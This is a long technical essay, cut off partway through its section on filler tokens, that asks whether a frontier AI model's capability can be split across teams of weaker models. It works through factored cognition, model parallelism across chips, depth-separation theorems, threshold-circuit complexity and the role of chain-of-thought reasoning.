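# Can a frontier AI model's capability be split across weaker models without loss?

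## What it means to split a model's capability

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, such as the strongest systems from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The simplest way to use one is a single call, in which the model gets the whole task and answers it with no program around it. The alternative is a team of several weaker models, or several copies of one model, that work on one task and exchange messages. Each member is called a piece, and the plan that divides the task into subtasks and combines the answers is called a decomposition. The question is whether a team of weaker pieces can do everything the frontier model does, and what that would require. Mathematicians have proved relevant theorems about depth, circuits, communication and unreliable parts. Other evidence comes from experiments on small networks trained for the purpose, from teams of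 language models, and from systems in everyday use.

Safety researchers care about splitting a model's capability because small steps with readable results between them should be easier to supervise than one long computation inside a model. That hope is behind the approach that the research organisation Ought describes in its primer *Factored Cognition* as breaking reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. If the split loses too much accuracy or costs too much money, developers will keep using the single powerful model, and nobody will benefit from the easier supervision.

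### Networks, passes and written reasoning

A neural network is a very long arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Its basic element, the unit, multiplies each input by a parameter, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. Units that work in parallel form a layer, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Training means running the network on examples and making small changes to the parameters until the outputs improve.

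Most language models are transformers, a kind of network that *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes from start to finish. A program first cuts the text into tokens, fragments that average about four characters of English. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 to 16,384 numbers, depending on the model. Every layer then updates every vector in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and then a feed-forward block transforms each position separately. The layers change the numbers in the vectors, called activations, but not the length of the vectors. After the last layer, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which has tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand entries, and the program picks one. This run from input to output is called a forward pass, and it yields one token.

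To get a second token, the program appends the first to the text and runs the network again. In chain of thought, the model uses this loop to write intermediate steps before its answer. As Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, the text of those steps goes back through all the layers to produce the next ones. Later passes can also use stored vectors from earlier positions, but only the written token carries a result from the top of the network back to the bottom.

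### A three-hop question and its costs

The question "Who employs the sister of Ann's boss?" can be answered from three facts: Ann's boss is Ben, Ben's sister is Carla, and Carla works for a bakery. This is a k-hop question with k = 3, because it takes three lookups and each depends on the one before. A model with a chain of thought can write "Ben", then "Carla", then "the bakery", doing no more than one lookup per pass. A model that must answer immediately has to do all three in a single pass.

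Models have become better at that but are still not reliable. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models on questions built from facts they already know, with no written reasoning allowed. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions right, and every model was at or near chance on four hops. Later in 2026, Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* put the limit of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at roughly four to five hops, against two to three for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That estimate is based on only 24 home-made prompts, and accuracy dropped quickly as hops were added. On one question, Astra's accuracy fell from 100% to 20% when Subramani replaced a city's name with a longer description that the model had to work out first.

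A network's layers do not match the steps a person would write down, with Ben in an early layer, Carla in a middle one and the bakery near the top. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) read out what the vectors encode at each layer of two small models. On longer questions, the final answer often became readable before the people or places that should lead to it. Their explanation is that early layers recall many loosely related facts at once and later layers select among them.

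Four quantities describe the resources used to produce an answer. Depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another; for a network, it is the number of layers. Width is how much happens in parallel at one step. Total work is all the computation across all the pieces, and the communication budget is how much the pieces send one another. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) defines these exactly for teams of language models. It represents a team's run as a graph in which each node is one agent at one moment and each arrow is a token that the agent writes for itself or sends to others. Depth is the length of the longest path through the graph, width is the number of agents, total work (which the paper calls size) is the number of nodes, and the communication budget is the number of nodes that send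 a message.

Suppose the three facts about Ann are split among three clerks, one fact each, and no clerk knows what the others hold. All three look for Ann's boss, and one announces "Ben". All three then look for Ben's sister, and another announces "Carla". After a third round, the last clerk announces the bakery. The team has used three rounds, nine lookups and three messages. One clerk with all three facts would need three rounds, three lookups and no messages, so the team has tripled the work and saved no time. In contrast, three clerks can count the people named Ann in three telephone books in about a third of the time one clerk would take, with only two numbers to pass on.

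A larger table can also replace a series of lookups. A clerk could answer the question about Ann in a single lookup from a table that lists, for each person, the employer of their boss's sister. But with 1,000 people and ten kinds of relation, there are 10,000 single facts and 1,000,000 three-step combinations to tabulate. Each further step makes the table ten times larger.

Width can also help a single pass. Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question as filler. This gave the model more positions to compute on in parallel but no extra layers, and Gemini 3 Pro's score on three-hop questions rose from 18% to the 34% quoted above.

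### The trivial answer

In one sense, a frontier model's capability can clearly be split without loss, because every large model consists only of connected units that can each do almost nothing alone. Data centres also split the largest models into bigger parts, because these models do not fit into the memory of one chip. Avesani and colleagues describe how GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, can be split across eight chips, with twelve of its 96 layers on each. Each chip runs its layers and sends the activations to the next.

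Engineers can also cut through the layers themselves. Suppose a layer multiplies its input X by a matrix of parameters W. Two chips can hold half of the columns of W each, and the two results, set side by side, are XW. Or each chip can hold half of the rows of W and the matching half of X, and then

XW = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂,

so the chips only have to add their partial results. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) combines the two. The feed-forward block has two multiplications, and the method splits the first by columns and the second by rows, which lets each chip apply the nonlinear function to its own slice without consulting anyone. Attention splits in a similar way. The chips then need just two exchanges per layer in a forward pass. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), combinations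 of such methods can train models with a trillion parameters.

Splitting a model across chips loses nothing except through rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different sums and occasionally a different token. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran the open model Qwen3-8B on one, two, four and eight chips. Changing only the number of chips made its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems vary by over 4%. They then fixed the order of additions in advance, using a tree that stays the same for any number of chips, and the outputs matched bit for bit.

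This perfect split requires a lot of data traffic. In an example from Avesani and colleagues, a small model the size of GPT-2 processes 32 passages of 1,024 tokens together, and about 50 megabytes must be exchanged twice in every layer. That is about 1.5 kilobytes per token in each exchange, or some 37 kilobytes per token over the model's twelve layers, while the token itself represents about four bytes of text.

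When a model is split by layer, the pieces are not useful on their own. A chip with layers 13 to 24 of GPT-3, for example, turns long vectors into other long vectors. It cannot answer a question, and a person who intercepted its output would see only numbers. But the assembled system has every ability of the original model, including any dangerous ones, and is no easier to supervise.

### Three choices that make the question real

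The question is well defined only once we specify what "weaker" means, what the models may pass to each other, and what counts as a loss.

A piece can be weaker because it has fewer layers, fewer parameters, or lower test scores. These do not always go together. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* (2026), Raschka describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that sends its vectors through the same 22 layers twice. This gives it the depth of a 44-layer network with about half the parameters, not counting the embedding and output layers. Which of two models scores lower can also depend on the test. In Greenblatt's experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 beat the newer Claude Opus 4.5 at answering multi-hop questions without written steps.

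Pieces can exchange activations, as the chips do, or text, as a team of language models usually does. An activation vector of 16,384 numbers at 16 bits each holds 262,144 bits, while one token from a vocabulary of 200,000 holds fewer than 18. Nobody knows how much of the vector's capacity a model uses, but text's lower capacity may matter in practice. Press reports say that part of Astra's network is looped like Nanbeige's, and Subramani suspects that this is why Astra manages so many hops, since a loop passes back far more information than one token holds. Text has the advantage that people can read it. The amount that pieces may exchange also matters, since a piece that may send ten thousand words can pass on things that a piece limited to "yes" or "no" cannot.

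The definition of loss is the choice people most often leave unstated. Accuracy, the obvious measure, is not enough, because a team can match a single call's accuracy and still do ten times the total work or take ten times as long. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that one agent can imitate any team in their formal model by taking the agents' turns one by one, with the same total work up to a constant factor. A team can therefore save time or hold more text than one agent could, but it cannot do the task with much less total work.

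The last kind of loss concerns training, because a split system that is possible in theory may still be very hard to find. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning...*, trained small networks from scratch to answer k-hop questions in a single pass. The number of layers needed grew only in proportion to k, but the amount of training data needed grew exponentially with k. A model can also learn every fact a question requires and still fail to combine them. In Liu and colleagues' data, Meta's Llama 3 8B had learned all the facts needed for 2,508 multi-hop questions but answered 1,294 of them incorrectly. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traces such failures to the second lookup. Models reliably combined two learned facts when the second followed patterns familiar from training, but failed when it did not.

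### Four ways of splitting

The simplest team is a set of parallel copies that vote. Each copy answers the whole question about Ann, and the team returns the most common answer. The copies share only their final answers, so voting can cancel out mistakes that differ between copies, but each copy must still solve the full three-hop problem.

A router instead sends each question to the specialist in its field. A mixture of experts, a network with many sub-networks trained together, routes each token in a similar way. Ann's case is hard for a router that chooses only once, because the specialist in families has no information about who works at the bakery.

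In a chain of steps, one model looks up Ann's boss and passes "Ben" to the next, which looks up Ben's boss and passes "Carla" on. Each model needs to do only one lookup. However, the time grows with the number of steps, and an early mistake makes all the later results wrong unless one of the models checks for errors.

A manager with workers can adapt to their answers. In the version that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues study for multi-hop questions, the manager sends a query to all the workers, one returns "Ben", and the manager then asks for Ben's sister. This arrangement requires someone to break the problem into steps. A person did this in the Ann example in a few seconds, but it may be the hardest part of solving a new scientific problem, and if a frontier model has to do it, the team has not replaced the frontier model. Real systems mix all four arrangements, for example a manager whose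 workers are themselves small groups that vote.

### One long computation or one large model

A hard task may need a long computation without needing a large model, though people often treat difficulty as proof that only a large model will do. A task needs one long computation if no method of reasonable size can finish it in a few sequential steps. It needs one large model if it has a part that smaller models cannot do, however long they run and however many of them exchange messages of the permitted kind. Ann's question takes three steps in order, but each step needs only a single fact that a tiny model can supply. A chain of a million such steps would be a very long computation, but it would still not need a large model, provided the small one made almost no mistakes.

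Looping reuses a model's layers to add depth without adding parameters. When *The 4th Dimension for Scaling Model Size* (2025) tested this, the amount of knowledge the model could store stayed almost constant, while its reasoning improved significantly. This suggests that storage depends mainly on the number of parameters, and that reusing them gives the model more steps for reasoning. Raschka points out that larger models also reason better, so storage and reasoning are not cleanly separate.

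Storing a lot of knowledge does not require one large model, because different facts can be stored in different models as long as one of them can tell which to query. Splitting is difficult when a single step draws on a great deal of knowledge at once and its intermediate results do not fit into a few sentences. When a task has no such step, a smaller model can often make up for its size by working longer. Raschka gives the commercial example of GPT-5.6 Luna, which is smaller than GPT-5.6 Sol but reaches similar performance with 80% more tokens.

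## Theorems on depth: what shallow networks cannot do cheaply

A depth separation is a proof that a small deep network can compute some function that a shallower network would have to be extremely large to compute. Such proofs matter for teams of models because a team adds width to a computation when its members work in parallel and depth when they work in sequence. The clearest example uses a function of a single number and can be proved by counting alone.

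### A sawtooth from repeated folding

The example uses rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. On the interval from 0 to 1, two of them make the tent map, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0:

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½).

The graph of T has two straight pieces. As x moves from 0 to ½, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, so the graph of T(T(x)) forms a complete tent. As x moves from ½ to 1, T(x) falls back to 0, and the graph of T(T(x)) forms a second tent. Composing two copies of T therefore gives four pieces, three copies give eight, and k copies give 2^k. At k = 20 the graph is a sawtooth with 1,048,576 pieces, and 20 copies of T, with 40 units in total, produce it exactly.

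*Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) shows that shallow networks are much worse than deep ones at making pieces. A network with one hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between the input and the final sum, adds up the graphs of its units. The graph of each ReLU bends only once, so the sum of w units has at most w + 1 pieces. Adding layers composes functions, which can multiply the number of pieces. A network with l layers of m ReLUs each has at most (2m)^l pieces, a bound that grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width.

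Allowing a shallow network some errors does not greatly reduce the number of units it needs. Suppose a function only has to be on the correct side of ½ at 2^k evenly spaced points, where the sawtooth alternates between 0 and 1. Telgarsky proves that a function with t pieces gets at least a fraction (2^k − 4t)/(3·2^k) of these points wrong. At k = 20, a network with one hidden layer needs at least 131,072 units to get fewer than one in six points wrong, compared with half for guessing.

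The same counting works for shallow networks with more than one hidden layer. In *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016), Telgarsky proves that for every k, some function can be computed by a network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units but not approximated well by a much shallower one. Every network with at most k layers and 2^k ReLUs has an average error of at least 1/64 on that function. For k = 20, the deep network has 24,012 units, and a 20-layer network with a million units still has at least that error. Zhao (2026), *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives a version with a less extreme function. For large L, composing the tent map L² + 2 times is enough to produce a function that no ReLU network with L layers and 2^L units can approximate well.

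### Averaging adds width, chaining adds depth

Suppose each member of a team is a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. Every member receives x, and the team returns the average of their outputs. Since an average is a rescaled sum, a team of N members is one network with a single hidden layer of 1,000·N units. To match the sawtooth exactly at k = 20, the team needs 1,048,575 kinks and therefore at least 1,049 members. At k = 40 it needs about 1.1 billion members, while a chain of 40 two-unit networks computes the same function with 80 units.

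The same argument applies to deeper members. Averaging N networks multiplies the number of pieces by at most N, so each step added to the chain doubles the number of parallel networks needed to replace it. Voting does not help either, because a member's yes-or-no answer can change at most once per straight piece, and the vote can change only where some member's answer does. Telgarsky's 2016 theorem also covers weighted sums of decision trees, a popular kind of ensemble, which would need more than 2^(k³) tree nodes in total.

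These theorems therefore limit parallel ensembles of shallow networks but not chains. The sawtooth requires one long computation but not a large model, because the members of the chain are identical and a single two-unit network applied k times in a row would do.

### How precise the messages must be

The chain's weakness is that every step doubles any error in the number passed on. Suppose messages hold ten binary digits and the input is 0.3, which rounds to 307/1024, or about 0.2998. The correct outputs are 0.6, 0.8, and then 0.4 and 0.8 alternating forever. The rounded chain starts close to these, with 0.5996, 0.8008 and 0.3984. But it gives 0.5 instead of 0.4 at the ninth step, 1 instead of 0.8 at the tenth, and 0 from the eleventh onwards. Each step uses up one binary digit of the input, so with b-bit messages the chain stays accurate for only about b steps.

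The sawtooth requires little communication. A chain of 40 steps needs messages of about 40 bits each, or about 1,600 bits in total. But a typical token holds fewer than 18 bits, so a chain that passed only one token per step would lose the answer after about 17 steps.

Other chains can be more forgiving. Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, a paper that lists OpenAI's GPT-5 as co-author, gives the general bound. If each step has an error of at most ε and stretches differences in its input by at most a factor K, the error after L steps is at most

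(1 + K + K² + … + K^(L−1))·ε.

With K = 2 this is almost 2^L·ε, but with K = 1 it is only L·ε.

The sawtooth cannot be built from steps that avoid magnifying errors, because the stretching that magnifies errors also produces the teeth. If each tent is scaled down until its slope is at most 1, repeated composition gives only a smaller tent. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) uses this fact to qualify Telgarsky's result: for this function, the advantage of depth disappears if networks are compared by the size of their weights (the numbers by which units multiply their inputs) instead of by the number of units.

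### What one extra layer can do

Telgarsky compares few layers with very many. In *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, Eldan and Shamir (2015) prove that a single extra layer can reduce the required network size just as much when there are many inputs. They count the final sum as a layer, so their two-layer networks have one hidden layer. Their function of d inputs depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin and oscillates rapidly as that distance grows. A three-layer network computes it with a width proportional to d^4.75. A two-layer network's mean squared error stays above a fixed constant unless its width grows exponentially with d, however large its weights are.

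The proof uses the fact that the output of each first-layer unit varies along only one direction in the d-dimensional input space. The unit's Fourier transform, which breaks its output down into waves, therefore lies on a single line through the origin. Eldan and Shamir's way of weighting errors thickens this line into a tube. Far from the origin, the tubes of w units cover only a fraction of about w·e^(−d) of all directions, but the target function has strong high-frequency waves in every direction. The network therefore needs a number of units exponential in d.

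An average of two-layer networks is itself a two-layer network, so this bound also applies to ensembles. But two such networks in a row are enough. The first sums the squares of the d inputs, which gives the squared distance from the origin, and the second applies the up-and-down function to that sum. The function's steepness grows only as a power of d, so the message between the networks needs a number of digits proportional to the logarithm of d, far fewer digits than the sawtooth requires.

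### Dimension, accuracy or steepness

The function is still unusually jagged and gets steeper as d grows, so it is unclear whether the number of inputs causes the difficulty. Dividing a steep function by a large number makes it less steep but shrinks the errors by the same factor, so a theorem about steep functions can always be restated as one about approximating less steep functions to very high accuracy.

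Safran, Eldan and Shamir (2019), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, therefore fixed the steepness, the accuracy and the size of the region, and let only the dimension d grow. The separation then disappeared for functions that depend only on distance from the origin, because a two-layer network with width polynomial in d can reach any fixed accuracy ε. The bound on that width, exp(O(ε⁻⁹·log(d/ε))), still grows enormously as ε shrinks. Venturi, Jelassi and colleagues (2021), in *Depth separation beyond radial functions*, extended the result to every deep network whose weights stay below a fixed size, again on a bounded region and at a fixed accuracy.

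The number of inputs, d, can still cause the difficulty by itself. Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024), in another paper called *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, constructed a function of fixed steepness, on a ball of radius 1, that three-layer networks compute efficiently. No two-layer network gets its error below 0.05 unless its width or its weights grow exponentially with d. They built the function by embedding in the ball the problem of deciding whether two bit strings both have a 1 in an odd number of positions. The result is consistent with that of Venturi and colleagues because the three-layer network may use weights that grow with d. The input points in this theorem cluster around exponentially many separate points. For input points spread evenly over a cube, earlier work by Hsu and others shows that two-layer networks of polynomial width can approximate every function of fixed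 steepness to any fixed accuracy.

How much a team of weaker models loses by replacing depth with width therefore depends on the accuracy required. If the problem is smooth and a rough answer is enough, a reasonable amount of extra width may make up for the missing depth.

### Why stronger separations are hard to prove

For circuits made only of AND, OR and NOT gates, similar theorems separate three layers from four, four from five, and so on. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) describes Telgarsky's theorem as the counterpart of this hierarchy for neural networks. The circuit results do not carry over to networks, because a network's units are stronger than those gates. For example, AND/OR/NOT circuits of constant depth need exponential size to decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, while a two-layer network needs only about as many units as there are bits.

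Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers*, knew of no proven separation beyond two layers versus three for networks whose depth stays constant as the number of inputs grows, and they explained why. They showed how to rebuild a ReLU network so that most of its layers form a threshold circuit, which is a network that takes bits as inputs and whose units output 1 when their weighted sum is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. A function that provably needed many ReLU layers would then provably need many threshold layers too, and computer scientists have tried for decades to prove results of that kind. Proving a separation between five ReLU layers and some larger constant would settle whether threshold circuits of depth three are weaker than deeper ones. A further obstacle from six layers upwards is that the usual methods of proof would also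 break pseudorandom functions, which produce outputs that look random and which most experts believe to exist.

This barrier does not apply to Telgarsky's theorem because its deep network gets deeper as k grows and its input is a real number with unlimited digits. At the 2^k test points, the label is the last binary digit of x, so if the network receives the k digits as separate inputs, one unit can copy the answer.

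Language models receive text as tokens from a finite list, so bits are the more relevant kind of input. In *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, Krishnan and Mossel (2026) prove a separation at every depth for bits, but only for exact answers. Their function reads n bits, each assigned a different prime, and multiplies the square roots of the primes whose bits are 1. A network with n + 1 layers and constant width can compute this by keeping a running product. Any network of depth d and width w that computes it exactly must satisfy w^d ≥ c·2^n for some constant c. Ignoring the constant, the lower bound on width for 40 bits is about a million at depth two and about a thousand at depth four.

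The proof is again a counting argument. A ReLU network's output is a sum of contributions from the paths through it. Each path is either on or off, and there are only about w^d paths. The 2^n possible products are independent: no combination of them with rational coefficients, not all zero, sums to zero. So combinations of fewer than 2^n path contributions cannot produce them all.

This separation no longer holds if the output needs only finitely many digits, because a shallow threshold circuit of polynomial size can add logarithms instead of multiplying and so compute the answer to exponentially fine precision. Krishnan and Mossel also prove that a comparable separation for yes-or-no answers, with weights of limited precision, would give an explicit problem outside TC0, the class of problems that constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size can solve. Finding such a problem is a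 central open question. For digital inputs and outputs, then, the known theorems neither rule out replacing a deep network with a much wider one of more than a few layers nor provide such a replacement.

### Every program is made of small parts

By contrast, some theorems show how much can be built from weak pieces. Tomaso Poggio of MIT and his colleagues call a function compositionally sparse if it can be computed by combining constituent functions that each take only a few inputs, where the number of constituents is polynomial in the number of inputs to the whole function. For example, the product of eight numbers can be computed in three rounds, using seven multiplications of two numbers each.

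Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, restate an earlier result on how many parameters this structure saves. To approximate such a function of d inputs to accuracy ε, a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of ε^(−d) parameters, while a deep network with the same structure as the function needs on the order of d·ε^(−2). With eight inputs and an accuracy of 0.1, that is 100 million parameters for the shallow network and 800 for the deep one, ignoring constant factors.

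They then prove a much broader claim, that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse. A function is efficiently computable if a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute it in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input. At each step the machine changes its state and one cell of its memory tape, using only the current state and the symbol in that cell. The computation can therefore be written as a circuit with one small gate for every cell at every step, each connected to the gates that influence it. This circuit has polynomially many gates. In Poggio's version no gate needs more than three inputs, and a neural network of constant size can replace each gate.

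The theorem applies to frontier models, since a forward pass is an efficient computation. However, it yields only the trivial split into tiny operations, and someone must already have the model to draw the circuit. The property is also too general to separate easy tasks from hard ones, because every task that a computer can do in reasonable time has it.

The theorem does not show how to find the constituents, and encryption illustrates how serious this omission is. A cipher with a secret key consists of simple gates and runs quickly for anyone who has the key, but someone who sees only its inputs and outputs should not be able to reconstruct it. Danhofer and colleagues acknowledge this limit and cite a 1986 theorem by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali. If one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, then no efficient algorithm can learn all polynomial-size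 circuits from examples of their inputs and outputs.

Danhofer and colleagues show that any efficiently computable function can be learned when there is training data for each constituent of one decomposition. They conjecture that chain of thought works for this reason, since each written step is a small problem that a model can learn. The result requires someone to have found a decomposition and recorded its steps. They leave open how much of this help a network needs, and which of a function's many decompositions it learns without it.

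### Whether gradient descent can learn functions that need depth

Even when a network could represent a function perfectly, training may never find the right parameters. Training usually relies on gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) used fractals to study this problem. Their simplest case starts with an interval and removes its middle third, then the middle third of each remaining part, and so on for n rounds. The network must tell whether a point lies in what remains or in one of the gaps. A deep network can do this with 2n + 1 layers of ten units by folding the parts on top of one another, much as the tent map does, while a shallow network needs a width that grows exponentially with n.

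Whether training succeeds depends on which gaps supply the examples. If all the examples come from the smallest gaps, a randomly initialised network almost certainly has no kink inside any of the tiny intervals that matter. The network is then linear on each interval, so the gradient contributions from positive and negative examples cancel, and the gradient over the whole distribution is zero. By the paper's bound, a network with 101 layers of ten units can represent the set after 50 rounds exactly. Under the paper's random initialisation, however, the same network has at least a 99% probability of starting with a zero gradient and an error of one half. Small random fluctuations in the training data can move the parameters, but they are very unlikely to lead to a solution.

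Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's experiments fit this picture. They trained networks on 50,000 points from two-dimensional fractals with five levels. When the examples were spread evenly over large and small gaps, deeper networks clearly did better, and a wide five-layer network made almost no errors. As more of the examples moved to the smallest gaps, the accuracy of the best five-layer networks fell sharply. The exception was the Sierpinski triangle, which wide networks learned either way.

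They also proved that, for the interval fractals, the deep network's gradient is exponentially small when every shallower network does hardly better than guessing. The strongest depth separations therefore rule out learning by gradient descent, and they conjectured that this holds for all distributions. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) later proved more generally, in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, that gradient descent on a deep network can learn a function only if shallow networks can approximate it at least weakly. Several well-known functions from depth-separation proofs do not meet this condition.

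This makes it unlikely that a frontier model's skills resemble the worst cases in the theorems, at least where it learned them from questions and final answers alone. A shallower model should do at least somewhat better than chance on such skills, but may still be far less accurate than the original. These limits do not apply in the same way when training covers the intermediate steps. A single tent is easy to learn from examples, and applying twenty learned tents in a row gives the sawtooth with a million pieces. This works only if someone knew to use tents as the intermediate steps and each copy is accurate enough that its errors stay small after doubling twenty times.

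## Theorems on circuits: what one pass can do and what many passes add

The theory of digital circuits deals with bits, so it describes language models more closely than the sawtooth does. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of gates that turns input bits into output bits. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. Computer scientists classify problems by how fast size and depth must grow as the input gets longer. A transformer has the same number of layers however long the text is, which limits what a single forward pass can do.

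### Why a forward pass is a shallow circuit

Threshold circuits are good at counting. Those with constant depth and polynomial size define the class TC0. Suppose a circuit must decide whether the number of 1s among five bits is odd. Five gates work in parallel, the first testing for at least one 1, the second for at least two, and so on up to five. If three of the bits are 1, the first three gates output 1 and the others output 0. A final gate adds these outputs with alternating signs, 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, and a total of 1 means that the count is odd. A circuit for more bits needs more gates but no extra depth.

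Arithmetic reduces to counting of this kind. TC0 circuits can add a long list of numbers, multiply, divide and approximate exponentials in constant depth. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that these operations are enough to compute a transformer's forward pass. Attention multiplies vectors to get scores, takes exponentials of the scores, adds over all positions and divides. The feed-forward block then does more multiplication and addition. Each operation takes a fixed number of levels and the model has a fixed number of layers, so the circuit's depth does not depend on the length of the text.

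Their proof assumes that the model's numbers have a few times log n bits for an input of n tokens, roughly enough to identify one position in the text. London and Kanade (2025) report in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that David Chiang extended the bound to much higher precision, with polynomially many bits per number.

Lower precision makes a forward pass weaker. London and Kanade prove that if the number of bits stays fixed as the text grows, a pass lies in AC0, the class of problems that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits can solve with only AND, OR and NOT gates. Such a pass cannot tell whether a count is odd or even on long inputs. Real models do most of their arithmetic with 16 bits or fewer, and pointing to one position among a million takes 20 bits, so either fixed or growing precision is a reasonable idealisation. *Separating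 quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) likewise places transformers roughly between AC0 and TC0, depending on precision.

### Following five cups

State tracking is the standard example of a task that seems too deep for one pass. Suppose five cups, A to E, are in positions 1 to 5, with a ball under cup A, and a magician makes six swaps.

| Swap of positions | Order of the cups | Position of the ball |
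|---|---|---|
| start | A B C D E | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E | 3 |
| 3 and 5 | B C E D A | 5 |
| 1 and 2 | C B E D A | 5 |
| 4 and 5 | C B E A D | 4 |
| 1 and 4 | A B E C D | 1 |

The order of the swaps matters, so counting how often each one occurs is not enough. The first two swaps put the ball in position 3, but in the opposite order they would have put it in position 2.

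Even so, nobody has to follow the swaps one at a time. One clerk can watch the first three swaps and note where each starting position ends up: 1→5, 2→1, 3→2, 4→4, 5→3. A second clerk can do the same for the last three swaps, without knowing where any cup is when they begin, and note 1→2, 2→4, 3→3, 4→5, 5→1. Together, the notes show that the ball goes from 1 to 5 and then back to 1, which matches the table.

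With more clerks, the team can merge notes in pairs, so that each new note covers a longer run of swaps. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of swaps, so a million swaps take about 20 rounds. A team of weak clerks can therefore do this task quickly. Each note still has five digits, so the total work is only a small multiple of what one clerk would do alone.

This method puts cup tracking in NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Every TC0 problem is also in NC1. Most experts believe that some NC1 problems are not in TC0, because TC0 circuits would have to do the work of those 20 rounds, and of the 30 rounds for a billion swaps, in the same fixed number of levels.

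### How five cups can imitate a circuit

David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking five cups through a list of shuffles is NC1-complete, meaning it is one of the hardest problems in NC1. He showed how to turn any NC1 circuit into such a list, in which each shuffle depends on a single input bit. If the circuit outputs 0, the cups end up where they started, and if it outputs 1, every cup ends up somewhere else.

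The main step builds an AND gate. Suppose shuffle X happens only if one part of the circuit outputs 1, and shuffle Y only if another part does. The list then contains X, Y, the reverse of X and the reverse of Y, in that order. If either X or Y does not happen, the other shuffle and its reverse cancel. If both happen, the four shuffles may not cancel, because order matters. For example, let X move the cups 1→2→3→4→5→1 and let Y move them 1→3→5→4→2→1. The four shuffles together then move them 1→3→2→5→4→1, so every cup changes place.

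The result is again a cycle through all five positions, so it can serve as the X or Y of the next AND gate. A NOT gate adds no shuffles, and AND and NOT together give every other gate. Each level of depth multiplies the length of the list by at most four, so a circuit of depth 10 becomes a list of at most 4^10 shuffles, or about a million. For circuits whose depth is a constant multiple of log n, the length of the list is polynomial in n.

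The construction needs five objects. With four or fewer, repeating this kind of step eventually leaves every object in its original place, and TC0 circuits can compute the result of a sequence of shuffles.

If TC0 circuits could track five cups through a sequence of swaps of any length, they could therefore solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be equal. Unless the classes are equal, a transformer with any fixed number of layers must fail in a single pass on long enough sequences of swaps.

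The theorem gives no figure for how long the sequences must be, and for real models they could be very long. If merging two notes took two layers, a 96-layer network could do 48 rounds of merging, enough for 2^48, or about 280 trillion, swaps, which is far more than fit in any model's input. So TC0 does not explain why a 96-layer model would lose track of the ball after fifty swaps. Such a model has failed to learn the merging method.

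### What written steps add

A model with a chain of thought can write the order after each swap ("BACDE", then "BCADE", and so on). Each pass then only has to apply one swap to the last order written, so a small transformer can handle any number of swaps.

Merrill and Sabharwal showed how a transformer's power depends on the number of steps it writes. If that number grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the model can do the cup task and every other task that requires tracking a fixed number of states. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. They cannot do more, because polynomially many passes that each take polynomial time still take polynomial time in total.

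Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved a similar result in 2024 by having a transformer write out a circuit's values gate by gate. Each pass uses attention to fetch the current gate's inputs, computes the gate's output and writes it as the next token. A circuit with a thousand gates takes about a thousand tokens, however deep it is, and the transformer's depth stays fixed.

The same effect appears in more familiar tasks. Guhao Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that transformers of fixed depth cannot evaluate arithmetic expressions or solve systems of linear equations directly, unless TC0 = NC1 or their size grows faster than any polynomial. A transformer of constant size can do both if it writes out the steps. They also studied dynamic programming, which builds the solution to a problem from the solutions to smaller subproblems.

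### Filler tokens, loops and teams

A pause token is a filler symbol, such as "…", that the program adds to the input before the model answers. The network processes all the pause tokens in one pass, so they add workspace but no steps to the computation.

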